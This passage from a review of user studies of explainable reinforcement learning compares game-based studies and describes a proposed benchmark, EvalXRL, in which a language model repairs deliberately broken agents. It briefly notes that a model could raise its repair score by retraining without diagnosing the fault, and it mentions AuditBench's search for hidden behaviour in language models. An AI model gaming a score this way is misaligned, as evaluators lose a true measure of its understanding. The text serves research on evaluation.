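| Pacman summaries | Yes | No, but some saw random clips | No | 133 paid online |
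| Ms. Pac-Man goals | Yes | No | No, but one goal was to lose | 100 paid online |
| Driving fault | Yes | No | One, planted | 13 students with some AI knowledge |

None of these studies meets all the conditions. The strategy game study comes closest for explanations aimed at the public. The driving experiment has the most realistic debugging task, but far too few people. If an explanation raised the share of people who find a fault from 50 to 70 per cent, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

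Games also make the task easier. Everything relevant is usually on the screen, the rules are short, and researchers can replay any moment. The strategy game had only four possible actions and allowed at least eight minutes per decision, whereas a power-plant operator in an emergency would have far less time and much more to look at. But familiarity with a game can mislead people, as when they assume that Ms. Pac-Man wants to survive.

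Studies with paid online participants can test whether members of the public can read a chart. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, participants spent a median of 14 minutes and faced no serious consequences if they were wrong. The results therefore can't show whether an engineer would find a fault after a week with the same tool, or whether operators would still read the explanations after a month. They also can't show what people do when a wrong diagnosis could injure someone, which is why Huber and colleagues name healthcare as an area for future studies.

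### Judging explanations by the faults they help fix

Tools that get poor results with the public may still be useful to developers. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of organisations using explanation methods, in which the main users were engineers debugging their own models. A saliency map that confuses most people could still help an engineer find a broken sensor. For such tools, the number of faults developers find and fix matters more than other people's satisfaction.

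Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people understand agents. Generated images helped people recognise the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship, and reward bars exposed impossible value estimates in LunarLander. But developers who report using their own method to find a fault might have found it just as quickly by reading the code. A convincing test would give the same faulty agents to two similar groups of developers, only one of which could use the method.

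Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that measures whether an explanation leads to a successful repair. It works as follows:

1. The researchers deliberately break an agent, for example by setting its discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99, or by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high.
2. A language model that can write and run code receives the broken agent and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, changing the settings to test its suspicions.
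3. It submits a repaired agent.
4. A separate program, which the language model can't alter, scores the repaired agent's performance from 0 to 1.

They would measure what an explanation method adds by comparing it with two extremes. In one, the language model has no explanation method but can still read the code and run experiments. In the other, it receives a description of the fault. For example, if the repaired agent scores 0.6 without help, 0.7 with reward bars and 0.9 with the description (invented numbers), the bars provide a third of the improvement that the description does.

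Using a language model makes it practical to test many methods and faults, but the results may not apply to people. A model might read thousands of Q-values that no engineer would look at, and gain nothing from a video that makes the fault obvious to a person. The researchers argue that the results would still be useful because language models increasingly do this kind of engineering work. They plan to compare language models with people, who could do the same repair tasks.

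A repair score can also be a poor measure of understanding. A language model could get a high score by retraining the agent from scratch, without learning what was wrong. An engineer might correctly find that a robot was never trained in winter but lack the winter data to fix it. Recording the diagnosis as well as the repair would distinguish these cases.

The benchmark is still only a design, and earlier results with language models are a reason for caution. In ALMANACS, a test of explanations for language models, no method helped another model predict behaviour better than it did without an explanation. In AuditBench, where AI investigators look for hidden behaviour in language models, tools that did well in separate tests often failed to help the investigators.
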